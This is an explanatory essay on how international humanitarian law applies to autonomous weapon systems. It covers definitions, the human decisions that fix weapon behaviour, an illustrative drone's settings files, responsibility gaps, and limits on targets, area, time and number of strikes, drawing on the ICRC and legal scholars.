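# Design constraints on autonomous weapon behaviour: engagement limits, warnings before force and surrender demands

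## What an autonomous weapon is and which rules of war it must meet

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Some are fairly crude systems that are decades old, and others are drones with image-recognition software. Because nobody gives an order at the moment of the strike, any restraint has to come from the hardware, the software, the settings, and the choice of where and when to activate it. A soldier can notice that an enemy has dropped his rifle and hold fire without anyone having planned for it, whereas an autonomous weapon will hold fire only if someone has planned for that situation.

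International humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, covers autonomous weapons as it covers any other. Apart from the treaties on mines, no treaty deals with them by name, so for now IHL's general rules apply. A UN conference in November 2026 ended without a mandate to negotiate such a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

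### How much the definition takes in

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that states have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons for international use. Two widely used definitions are nearly the same, however. The US Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which governs American practice, calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, uses much the same test.

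The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* also explains that the weapon's sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. The weapon strikes when the readings match a "target profile", a general pattern such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. Most of the legal problems arise because the user therefore does not choose the particular object or person that gets hit, and probably will not know in advance what it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen.

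Neither definition requires any AI. A mine qualifies: someone lays it, and weight or movement sets it off. Close-in weapon systems qualify too, at least in their automatic modes. These are the fast-firing guns on warships that shoot down incoming missiles. So do active protection systems, which do a similar job for armoured vehicles, and some loitering munitions, which are drones with a warhead that circle an area until a target turns up. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a legal defence of autonomous weapons, adds missiles that home in on radar emissions, and remarks that the same definition would cover the Terminator. (The Department of Defense leaves mines out of its directive, although they fit its wording.)

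This breadth causes problems for both sides of the debate. Anyone who argues that autonomous weapons cannot comply with the law has to explain what is wrong with a naval gun that shoots at missiles. The opposing argument, that navies have used autonomous weapons for decades without disaster, is mostly about such guns, and their record is little evidence of how a drone would perform when hunting for soldiers in a town. The ICRC describes the usual practice today as narrow: targets such as missiles, radars and warships, places without civilians, weapons that are often fixed in position, and almost always an operator who can step in. Mines are the big exception, and they did enough harm that many states banned anti-personnel mines.

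Practice is now moving away from that pattern, though it is hard to establish how far. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* observes that the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that finds and destroys radar emitters, arguably meets the Pentagon's definition. The article also covers two more recent, less clear cases. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 UN report that Turkish Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating forces in Libya with no data link to an operator, but the manufacturer disputes that the weapon was autonomous. In February 2025, Russia deployed the V2U, which can reportedly find and strike targets on its own. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, is inconsistent about the V2U's significance. It states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and a few pages later that Russia is already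 fielding fully autonomous systems.

### What falls outside it

A weapon counts as autonomous only if it selects and strikes targets itself. A remotely piloted drone is therefore not an autonomous weapon if a person looks at the video feed, picks the target and fires, even if the drone can fly itself home or hold its own altitude.

A missile that chases a target chosen by a person also falls outside the definition. The Department of Defense calls such a weapon "semi-autonomous". The category includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch, provided that the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will find only the intended targets when it activates. The same missile would be hard to fit into that category if the crew fired it into a crowded strait with no particular ship in mind. Instead of a single object, the operator may choose a "specific target group", such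 as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

That distinction can become unclear within minutes. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for the tanks one by one, the directive's wording does not settle whether a human has still selected those targets.

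The remaining exclusion is software that only advises. A program that ranks possible targets on a screen for an officer to accept or reject is a decision support system, which the ICRC treats separately from autonomous weapons. CSIS objects that software can increasingly assign targets and direct whole fleets of drones, and proposes counting the software itself as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. That seems logically right, since the American test concerns the human's role and not what the weapon is made of. A program that actually waits for a human decision would still be excluded.

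A weapon can also be capable of more than its users let it do. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out a whole mission unaided. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator still makes the final decision on each strike. Just Security concludes that users are running a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

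### One engagement from start to finish

Take a warship's close-in gun in automatic mode. The details here are simplified, but the sequence holds for other autonomous weapons.

1. The crew activate the gun. Before this moment people have settled everything: what it may shoot at, in which directions, and whether to use it at all. After it, the gun needs no further human action in order to fire.
2. The radar scans, and measures the speed, heading and distance of whatever it detects. A supervisor watching the display can switch the gun off.
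3. Software compares those readings with the target profile, for example something small, fast and closing on the ship. The supervisor can still veto a match, if the display shows it in time.
4. The gun fires. The supervisor can cut the burst short, but nobody can call back the rounds already in the air.
5. The gun stops, because the target is gone, because it has left the permitted sector, or because the supervisor has shut the system down.

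How much a supervisor can do after activation depends on the time available. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last 1,500 metres in five seconds, which is enough time to hit a switch but leaves little time to decide whether to. The Department of Defense reserves the term "operator-supervised" for weapons whose operators can step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", a demanding standard at that speed. A loitering munition out of radio contact has no supervisor, so activation is the last human decision. Unless its makers built in self-neutralisation, which renders it harmless after a set time or event, a mine can remain active long after the war.

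According to the ICRC, errors can come from the target profile, the sensors, the software that triggers the strike, and the accuracy of the strike itself. The profile is the easiest of these to overlook. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an anti-tank weapon released in an area with heavy construction vehicles. If some of those vehicles, such as bulldozers, fit the profile, the weapon may attack them even though it is working as designed.

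Lawyers also disagree about when the "attack" begins in this sequence. The ICRC holds that each strike is an attack that starts at activation, because the law requires a human to judge whether an attack is lawful, and no human chooses anything after activation. It points to the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply from the moment of laying. On this view, the person who activates the weapon must be satisfied beforehand that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is on, would be lawful. This requirement is hard to meet, and it gets easier only as the range of possible strikes gets smaller.

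### The rules on attacks

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never ratified it, but the ICRC lists the same core rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty.

The basic rule is distinction: fighters must tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and attack only combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature and remain so. A school or a bridge becomes a military objective only if the enemy uses it or plans to use it for military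 purposes, and it can become a civilian object again within hours.

An attack on a lawful target must also be proportionate. It is illegal if the attacker should expect civilian harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law allows attacks that knowingly kill civilians as a side effect if the expected harm is not excessive, but it gives no formula for weighing that harm against the military advantage. Destroying a truckload of ammunition might justify some risk to a nearby house if a battle depends on it, but none if the war is nearly over.

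Precautions in attack are practical duties that support the other two rules. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, and in some circumstances give warning. The treaty places several of these duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", meaning people.

Enemy soldiers have protection too once they are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. Article 41 sets out three ways to get there:

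- A person qualifies if "he is in the power of an adverse Party", as a prisoner is.
- He qualifies if "he clearly expresses an intention to surrender", even before anyone has taken him prisoner.
- And he qualifies if he is unconscious or "otherwise incapacitated by wounds or sickness", so that he cannot defend himself.

In each case the protection lasts only as long as the person "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape". A wounded man who keeps shooting remains a lawful target.

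Article 41 also covers anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight, so an attacker cannot escape it by failing to look. But what an attacker should recognise depends on what they could reasonably know at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* compares an infantryman clearing a trench, who can hear a man screaming, with a helicopter crew overhead, who cannot, and argues that the law requires less of the crew. Designers choose an autonomous weapon's sensors, but this argument gives them only limited scope to lighten the duty by fitting a cheap one, because the paper also holds that an attacker must either be able to recognise incapacity or be limited to attacking people who are clearly still able to fight.

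The ICRC argues that an autonomous weapon's fixed target profile suits only targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. This would mean objects that are military by nature. Use against people would be "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with the law, because their status can change and their behaviour varies endlessly. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, and that a weapon which would be unlawful in a city may be lawful in a desert tank battle. The two positions are fairly close on weapons aimed at military equipment away from civilians. They differ on weapons aimed at people, and much of that disagreement depends on what a machine can recognise.

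### Orders stricter than the law, and policing

Soldiers usually operate under tighter limits than the law sets. Their own side issues rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how they may use force. The law might let a patrol shoot an enemy soldier on sight, while the patrol's rules of engagement allow it to fire only if fired upon, or only with a senior officer's approval. The reasons may be political or tactical, or depend on what allies will accept. A commander can change these orders overnight, but they can never permit what the law forbids.

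The Department of Defense requires operators to follow both the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement. Its definition of an "unintended engagement" refers to the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, so a lawful strike can still count as a failure. A weapon designed with only the law's limits built in would be too permissive for many of its missions.

The rules for policing are stricter still, because the police aim to arrest people rather than defeat an enemy, and everyone, including the suspect, keeps the right to life under human rights law. In war, a soldier may attack an enemy combatant simply for being a combatant, even if he is asleep. The UN's 1990 principles on police firearms broadly allow shooting at a person only to meet a grave and imminent threat to life or limb, and only when milder means are not enough. Proportionality in war means weighing harm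 to bystanders against military gain, while in policing it also takes account of harm to the suspect. Soldiers must also follow policing rules in some situations, such as controlling a crowd in occupied territory, so a weapon set up for the battlefield could be unlawful at a nearby checkpoint.

Engineers can turn some of these rules into machine behaviour, while others stay with the people who use the weapon. A limit on where the weapon may fire can be written as a set of coordinates. "Tank" can be written as a target profile, though some bulldozers will also match it. No sensor can measure what counts as "excessive". A man raising his hands falls in between, because a camera can register the gesture, but someone must decide in advance that the weapon will look for it and what it will do next.

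## How human decisions fix what the weapon will do

Four groups of people shape what an autonomous weapon does before it strikes: the developers who build it, the lawyers who review it, the commander who sets it up for the mission and the operator who switches it on. Each group can choose only among the options the earlier ones left open. For instance, a commander can restrict a drone to attacking tanks only if its developers gave it a way to tell tanks from other vehicles.

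In practice, armed forces divide decisions about a weapon into many stages. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes Australia's system, which runs from the legal and policy basis of a design, through testing and review, to strategic guidance and then the separate decisions to deploy and to use the weapon. The system requires an auditable record of these decisions.

### From the workshop to the launch

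The developers' choices are the hardest to undo. The hardware they choose limits what the weapon can do. Wood (2026) points out in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that a drone with one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Sensors limit what the weapon can react to. If its radar and microphones cannot distinguish a tank from a bulldozer, changing its settings later will not correct that.

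Developers also write the target profile and, if the software learns to recognise targets from examples, choose the training data. A recogniser trained on summer photographs may do badly in snow. Developers choose the default action, which the weapon takes when its other instructions don't cover the situation. They also decide whether anyone can intervene later, since an operator can abort an attack only if the weapon was built to allow it. The ICRC wants every autonomous weapon to let its user monitor it and deactivate it in time. Where that is impossible, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, with a backup mechanism. Developers do not determine where the weapon will go or whether its users will keep to the conditions in which it works.

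The legal review comes next. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined it to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers can reject the weapon or attach restrictions, such as keeping it away from farmland. They assess its normal or expected uses, not each future attack, so a rifle passes even though someone may later shoot a civilian with it. The ICRC adds that a change to how the weapon selects or engages targets, including a change caused by machine learning, requires a new review.

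The commander then chooses the weapon for a mission and sets what it may attack, where, for how long, and how strong a match it needs before attacking. Some of the most useful restraints at this stage do not require changing the machine. Wood suggests sending a tank-hunting weapon out at night, when the enemy's tanks are still in the field but the farmers have gone home. Wood also borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out, and argues that human control belongs in the policy loop. The commander still cannot determine what the weapon will actually encounter.

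The operator activates the weapon and so decides when it starts. The operator also makes the last check that the settings still suit the situation, and may be able to supervise the weapon and abort afterwards. How well this supervision works depends on the person as well as the abort control. Devitt warns that people stop paying attention when they supervise a machine that does very little. If it acts faster than they can follow, they lose the sense of being in charge and may avoid intervening, even when things go badly, for fear of being blamed.

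### One drone, two settings files

Suppose an army has a small drone that carries four anti-armour bombs. Its camera feeds a recogniser, software that gives each vehicle a label such as "tank" or "military truck" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The drone and all the numbers here are imaginary. Before each flight, the commander's staff load one of two settings files.

| Setting | File A | File B |
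|---|---|---|
| Target types | Tanks | Tanks and military trucks |
| Confidence threshold | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Action when in doubt (score up to 0.15 below the threshold) | Hold fire and send a picture to the operator | Strike if there is a target above the threshold within 100 metres |
| Action when the radio link fails | Stop attacking and fly home | Carry on under the same settings |

The drone reaches a farm and finds three vehicles parked close together. The first is a tank in the open, which the recogniser labels "tank, 0.97". The second is a tank half under a camouflage net, which it labels "tank, 0.88". The third is a farmer's flatbed truck carrying irrigation pipes, which it labels "military truck, 0.64". A minute later, enemy jamming cuts the radio link.

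Under File A, the drone bombs the tank in the open. The tank under the net falls short of 0.95, so the drone holds fire and sends the operator a picture. It does nothing about the truck, because trucks are not on its list. The link fails before the operator can answer, and the drone flies home with three bombs.

Under File B, both tanks score above 0.75, so the drone bombs them. The truck's score puts it in doubt, but the drone bombs it too because there are tanks next to it. After losing the link, the drone keeps looking for vehicles to hit with its last bomb.

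Trucks parked beside tanks often carry their fuel and ammunition, so a commander expecting an armoured attack at dawn would have reason to choose File B and destroy them. But the ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if the user activates the weapon where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. By that test, using File B over farmland looks unlawful even before the drone takes off. File A has a drawback too, because the tank that survived under it may kill people the next day.

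If one line of File B had been changed to make the drone hold fire when in doubt, the drone would have destroyed both tanks and spared the farmer, a better result than either original file gave. But it is easy to choose the best settings for a scene after seeing it. Even with this change, the drone would also have bombed the truck if the truck had scored 0.76.

Devitt explains that a recogniser's 95% confidence in an enemy truck measures how well the object fits the recogniser's own model, which may be a poor guide to the real world. A threshold of 0.95 therefore does not mean that the drone will be wrong one time in twenty. An enemy can fool the recogniser with cardboard cut-outs of wheels, or fog can make every vehicle look like a truck. Raising the threshold will not help much if the wrong identifications have high scores.

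### Written rules and learned behaviour

All four settings are explicit rules, so anyone who can read the software can work out what they do. The rule "If the link fails, fly home" has the same effect every time, provided the drone detects the failure.

The recogniser, by contrast, has no written rules for what a tank looks like. Developers ran thousands of labelled pictures through a training procedure, which adjusted a very large set of numbers until the labels mostly came out right. Engineers can inspect all of those numbers, but they can't predict from them, or from the training examples, which pictures will score above 0.95. McFarland (2016), in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, notes that real situations always differ somewhat from the examples, which makes training prone to error.

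Engineers can still limit a weapon's behaviour when they cannot read how its recogniser works. Explicit code can block any strike outside a given area, or any strike after the fourth, whatever label the recogniser produces. The ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed strike against coded rules, works on this principle. Testers can also measure how often the recogniser errs on images like those it will process on the mission. Neither method produces a list of every object the recogniser will mistake for a tank.

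Some explicit rules are weaker than they look because they depend on labels assigned by a trained recogniser. File A does not allow attacks on trucks, but if the recogniser labels a truck "tank, 0.96", the drone will bomb it even though the rule was applied as written. A cap on the number of strikes does not have this weakness because it does not depend on identifying the targets.

Test results stay relevant if the recogniser stops learning before launch, because it then normally gives the same picture the same score each time. If it keeps learning in flight, the weapon that strikes will differ somewhat from the one the reviewers approved.

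The ICRC holds that a weapon is indiscriminate by nature if its users cannot understand, predict or explain its output, and calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". Weapons that learn after an attack starts heighten this concern, as do complex swarms, whose combined behaviour people can forecast only as a range of probabilities. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* replies that predictability is a matter of degree. It argues that a less predictable weapon has fewer lawful uses, and that the commander should ask whether the weapon is predictable enough for the mission.

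This reply is convincing for a frozen recogniser that developers have tested in similar conditions. It is much less convincing for a weapon that learns in flight, because developers tested the weapon before it changed. Wood argues for autonomous weapons on the assumption that they do not learn in flight.

### Whose conduct is it?

People settle so much beforehand that the weapon's conduct may simply be theirs, and McFarland comes close to saying so. On this account, the systems that raise legal problems are those programmed to "make decisions" that the law regulates. "Decide" here means only that the computer starts an action because of its program and not on an operator's command. Such programming moves control over the decision, and responsibility for it, away from the soldier who would once have made it and towards the people who develop and deploy the system. The machine has no legal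 duties of its own, and McFarland thinks it unlikely that it ever will.

Wood's version goes further. Put together from the two papers, it runs roughly like this:

1. The rules in question govern attacks, which Additional Protocol I defines as "acts of violence against the adversary".
2. Only an agent can act.
3. An autonomous weapon is not an agent. It can only "execute processes", some of them fixed and some probabilistic, much as a guided missile follows its program.
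4. So the weapon cannot attack anyone. People attack, by deploying it.
5. Those people choose the target profile, the place and the time, and can therefore foresee and limit what the weapon will do.
6. Its conduct is therefore theirs, and the weapon is an extension of their will.

The argument depends on step 5: what the weapon does counts as its users' conduct to the extent that they could foresee and limit it. The first four steps support the conclusion less than they seem to. The ICRC also insists that a human always makes the decision to attack, yet it wants to ban many of these weapons. And the fact that a weapon is not an agent does not make what it does its users' conduct, just as a landslide is not the conduct of people standing nearby.

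Wood defends the conclusion with the example of a thermostat that cools an office whenever its owner puts on a thick sweater. A colleague visits whose medical condition makes the cold dangerous, which the thermostat has no way to detect. Wood argues that the thermostat is still under the owner's control, and that the owner is at fault for forgetting the colleague. The example is aimed at the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who hold that people meaningfully control a system only if it responds to the relevant moral reasons. Wood replies that international law does not require this of weapons, which seems correct as a point of law. But a thermostat's owner has a pretty good idea of what it will do, and whether people can predict a weapon's behaviour that well is in dispute.

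*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* applies the same reasoning to mistakes that the user expects. In its example, a commander can attack an enemy command centre with a bomb or with an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The bomb would kill everyone inside, usually including five to ten civilians. The drone would probably kill three to five civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. The paper argues that the target is the command centre either way. The civilian deaths therefore count as incidental harm, which the commander must weigh against the military advantage, and if both weapons would achieve the objective, the law requires the drone.

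On the ICRC's view that each strike is a separate attack, a shot at a cleaner would seem to be an attack on a civilian, which no military advantage can excuse. Yet a commander who chose the bomb over the drone to keep the legal categories clear would kill more cleaners. But the paper's solution has the ugly consequence that a weapon that regularly picks out civilians and shoots them could be lawful as long as it shoots few enough of them.

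### When nobody foresaw the strike

Critics object that nobody would be morally responsible for some killings by autonomous weapons, a problem philosophers call a responsibility gap. According to Devitt, the usual conditions of moral responsibility are that a person is free to decide, knows the circumstances, is capable of making the decision and can foresee its consequences reasonably well. If an autonomous weapon kills a civilian in a way that nobody could have foreseen, neither the commander nor the developers meet the last condition, and blaming the machine makes no sense.

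When the imaginary drone bombs the farmer's truck under File B, there is no gap, because the commander put trucks on the list, accepted a low threshold and sent the drone over farmland.

Suppose instead that File A was loaded and the drone bombed a combine harvester, after tests had shown that the recogniser makes this mistake with one harvester in 500. The commander did not intend to bomb a harvester but knowingly took the risk, as artillery officers do when they fire shells that sometimes fall short. The commander must answer for whether the risk was worth taking, given how many harvesters were likely to be in the area.

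If the recogniser instead fails on something that no reasonable tester would have thought to include, perhaps nobody is to blame. This gap in responsibility is real, but ordinary weapons have it too, for instance when a hidden flaw in a missile's fin sends it into a house. The objection is serious if such failures are much more common with learned software, which depends on the software and how well people have tested it.

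The hardest case is a weapon whose behaviour its user cannot predict at all, because step 5 fails. Wood maintains that someone who fires a rifle blindly into the air controls it and is using it criminally, even though they cannot say where the bullets will land. By the same logic, a commander who launches an unpredictable weapon is answerable for launching it. But recklessness is different from, and usually less serious than, deliberately killing a particular family, so the blame may still fall well short of the harm.

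The wrong person can also be blamed. Devitt uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. An operator with five seconds to veto a strike is an obvious example. McFarland's shift of responsibility towards developers looks fairer in such a case, but the precautions that the treaty assigns to people planning an attack are hard to apply to a software engineer who left the project years before it. McFarland suggests that IHL may be limited in how well it can regulate the changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons.

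### Writing the commander's limits down

After a bad strike, it may be hard to establish what the commander knew and was prepared to accept. Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, proposes that commanders record this beforehand in an "advance control directive". It is modelled on the advance care directive, which patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments, such as tube feeding, in case they become too ill to decide. Commanders likewise have to decide in advance, because nobody can intervene when the weapon is out of contact or too fast.

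The planning matters as much as the directive. The commander would work through the mission in simulation with lawyers and technical experts. They could slow down a simulated cyber defence system so that people can follow each step, or speed up a simulated underwater patrol that would be tedious in real time. Devitt suggests that the directive include the weapon's vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather that suit it, the authorised missions and the commander's attitude to risk. It would also separate the functions the manufacturer designed from the behaviour the commander authorised, which is useful when several people might share the blame.

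Human decisions about a weapon's behaviour should also cover inaction. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should reveal its position to help people on a stranded boat. A developer is unlikely to have decided this, and unless someone does, the vessel will sail past the boat.

In the drone example, the settings file contains the number 0.75, and the directive would record who chose it, which test results they had seen, and why they thought it acceptable to include trucks. As with a patient's consent, the signature means little if the signer received misleading or partial information.

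Devitt admits that the medical precedent is not encouraging. Plenty of evidence shows that care directives have failed to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses take turns that the earlier conversations did not cover. Devitt replies that people can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it will not depart from what they agreed. That consistency is also a weakness, because a doctor or relative can interpret a care directive that does not fit the situation, while a drone will apply its settings even in situations the commander never imagined.

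The idea therefore works best for narrow tasks in simple surroundings, such as Devitt's example of a torpedo sent to disable a ship. Over farmland, it would not make the recogniser more accurate, though it might make the commander think harder about the trucks and would help the inquiry afterwards.

### Does a built-in precaution satisfy the duty?

According to the ICRC, restraints built into a weapon do not by themselves satisfy the legal duty of precaution. A self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse may be a good idea, but the duty continues after the settings are in place. Attackers must keep their information up to date until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, in case they have to call it off. Instructions issued in advance, whether in an advance control directive or a settings file, are not enough on their own.

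Suppose File A also switches the drone's weapons off after an hour, and a scout reports that refugees will reach the farm in thirty minutes. Even with the timer working perfectly, the weapons could still be on when the refugees arrive. If the drone is still on the ground, the commander must shorten the flight or cancel it, and if it is in the air, someone must recall it while the link lasts.

Technical features matter more under the duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm. The ICRC says this duty may require a commander to choose an autonomous weapon that the operator can quickly deactivate over one without that feature. It may even rule out autonomous weapons if another feasible weapon would allow a warning or a human check before the strike. A commander who chose a weapon too fast for anyone to intervene cannot use its speed as an excuse. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*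 relies on the same duty when it prefers the drone to the bomb at the command centre, so the duty can also favour autonomy.

Much then depends on the word "feasible", which means practicable in all the circumstances, including military ones. On a front where jamming has made remotely piloted drones useless, a commander can fairly argue that no weapon with a human check was available. That would excuse using an autonomous drone more easily than using File B, because before take-off the staff could have changed the file's setting for what the drone does when in doubt, and the drone would still have destroyed both tanks.

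## Limits on targets, place, time and number of strikes

The simplest limits work no matter how badly a weapon recognises targets. A commander can restrict the weapon to a certain area, a certain period and a certain number of strikes, and its makers can ensure that it becomes harmless afterwards. Limiting the types of target is slightly more demanding, because a sensor has to tell the types apart.

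### How each limit works and how it fails

A limit on target types is a list of target profiles, and the weapon attacks only what matches one of them. The limit is most dependable when the hardware imposes it. A missile whose only sensor is a radar receiver cannot home in on a bus, because a bus emits no radar. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow 2015) cites the American CAPTOR, a sea mine that contains a torpedo and was meant to attack only submerged enemy submarines.

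A list of permitted targets fails when something not on the list matches a target profile. The ICRC thinks a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to detect the sonar signature, shape and course of a type of military submarine, but it sees a high risk that a weapon meant for utility trucks carrying soldiers will hit similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians. Armies add to the problem by using civilian vehicles. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* reports that Russia and Ukraine have both used them for supplies, medical evacuation and assaults. A weapon with only tanks on its list will not attack those vehicles, but adding them to the list would endanger other people who use similar vehicles.

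To enforce a geographic boundary, the software has to check the target's position as well as the weapon's, or a drone just inside the line could fire across it. It also has to leave a margin for the blast. These checks depend on knowing where the weapon is, usually from satellite signals that an enemy can jam. A jammed drone can estimate its position from its own movements, but the error grows with time. If it grows by a kilometre an hour (an illustrative figure), after half an hour the drone may be 500 metres from where its software places it.

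False signals are worse than jamming because the software may not detect them. In 2012, researchers redirected an unmanned aircraft with a fake GPS signal, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. A drone with a falsified position could bomb a village outside its permitted area while its log showed it inside the boundary.

The map can also be out of date. Fields that were empty on Monday may contain a refugee camp by Thursday, and a drone that navigates accurately will still fly to the camp. Only newer information, or a mission short enough for the map to stay accurate, reduces this risk.

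Engineers can set a time limit with a timer that starts at launch and later switches the weapon off. If the clock stops, the weapon may never switch off, and if a power failure resets the clock, the countdown may begin again. It is safer to rely on something that runs out, such as fuel. A drone with fuel for 40 minutes cannot search for targets for two hours, even if its clock fails, although its warhead may still be live after it lands.

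A cap on strikes can be a software counter or just the number of munitions on board. It limits the damage a drone can do, since a drone with four bombs can bomb at most four wrong targets. But a cap on each drone does little to limit the total damage if an army launches a hundred of them. A shared cap for the whole swarm requires the drones to report their strikes to each other, which jamming can prevent, so dividing the allowance among them before launch is more reliable.

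Finally, the weapon can disarm itself. *Amended Protocol II* (1996), a treaty on landmines and booby traps, distinguishes three ways: self-destruction destroys the munition, self-neutralisation uses a built-in mechanism to make it inoperable, and self-deactivation happens when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out permanently. If a self-destruction mechanism's timer or fuse fails, the munition may stay armed. Battery exhaustion is more dependable, but a deactivated mine looks much like a live one, so farmers have to stay off the field until someone clears it.

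Engineers can design the weapon to stop after most of these faults, for example by blocking strikes when it has no position fix. But the enemy can then stop the weapon with a jammer. This gives commanders a reason to prefer a setting like File B's, under which the drone carries on, even though a boundary is least reliable then.

### The duty to answer for every possible strike

The ICRC argues for tight limits because it holds that the user must judge every strike before activating the weapon. It says users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will comply with the law, whoever or whatever triggers them, and must allow for reasonably foreseeable changes after activation.

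Nobody can do this for a large and varied set of strikes. A larger area may contain more things that fit the profile, and people have more time to move during a longer operation. In a city, the user would also have to consider indirect harm, such as the effect on a hospital if a strike cuts off its electricity. The ICRC therefore wants to limit the targets, area, duration and number of strikes, and to keep the weapons away from civilians altogether.

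The proportionality rule also supports these limits. Some states weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack as a whole, and the ICRC accepts this if the whole is "a finite event with defined limits". If several loitering munitions attack radars as part of one assault on an air defence system, the commander may judge each strike in light of the advantage expected from the whole assault. If a drone spends all day hitting unrelated vehicles, each strike has to be justified by its own military advantage.

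The ICRC does not seem to mean "any and all possible strikes" literally, which would rule out nearly every weapon, since any missile can go astray. Elsewhere in the same paper, it asks for "a reasonable degree of certainty" about a weapon's effects and calls an attack indiscriminate when civilian vehicles "could reasonably be expected" to trigger strikes. It is unclear how large a risk these standards allow. *Target profiles* (2020), by Article 36, a British group that works on weapons law, examines how people encode a thing as a target and how a commander keeps control without knowing where and when force will occur. It argues that existing law gives no straightforward answers.

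### Counting the expected errors

Some arithmetic makes the disagreement easier to see. The expected number of wrong strikes is the number of civilian vehicles a weapon encounters per square kilometre per hour, multiplied by the area, the time and the chance of mistaking such a vehicle for a target. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| | Short mission over farmland | Long mission over farmland | Long mission over desert |
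|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian vehicles met per km² per hour | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Area | 10 km² | 100 km² | 100 km² |
| Time | 2 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Civilian vehicles met in total | 10 | 500 | 1 |
| Chance of a false match | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Expected wrong strikes | 0.1 | 5 | 0.01 |

An expected 0.1 wrong strikes means about one wrong strike for every ten such missions. The long mission over farmland covers ten times the area for five times as long, so the same drone and software produce fifty times as many errors. If the errors are independent of each other, the chance of completing a mission without a wrong strike falls from about 90% to less than 1%.

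Better software alone would make the long farmland mission as safe as the short one only if developers cut the false match rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 5,000. The commander could get the same result without new technology by drawing a smaller box and setting a shorter timer, although the drone would then find fewer tanks.

The desert mission is safer than either, despite its size, because there is almost nobody to hit by mistake. Where a commander uses a weapon can matter more than how tightly its area and time are limited.

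A cap on strikes, by contrast, protects civilians by limiting how much the weapon does, without making it more accurate. Suppose that on the long farmland mission the weapon would also correctly strike 19 tanks, making 24 strikes in all, 5 of them wrong. If tanks and civilian vehicles turn up in random order, a cap of four strikes reduces the expected number of wrong strikes from 5 to about 0.8, but roughly one strike in five is still wrong.

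The figures depend on shaky assumptions. Errors tend to cluster. If the recogniser mistakes one harvester for a tank, it will probably make the same mistake with others of that model. The number of vehicles on the roads changes with the hour and the season, and changes faster when people are fleeing. The 1% figure would come from tests, which may not resemble the battlefield. The number of people in a wrongly struck vehicle also varies, from perhaps one on a tractor to fifty on a coach.

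### How much error can be lawful?

Using a weapon expected to make 5 wrong strikes looks unlawful under the ICRC's test, because civilian vehicles can certainly be expected to trigger it. The case is harder to judge if the expected number is 0.1. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that the mere possibility of hitting civilian objects by mistake does not make using a weapon unlawful, because distinction governs particular uses. In Wood's example, using an anti-tank weapon that may strike construction vehicles may still be lawful if destroying the enemy's armour is militarily critical, no available weapon for the job is more discriminate, and the risk to civilians does not outweigh the advantage.

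On this view, the 0.1 mistakes per mission are a harm to be weighed, and even 5 might be acceptable if the alternative were shelling the whole district. Wood has the stronger argument here, because it would be odd to forbid a drone that makes one mistake in ten missions while allowing artillery that does more harm. Wood's treatment of the mistakes as incidental harm is more doubtful, for the reasons discussed in the example of the drone at the command centre.

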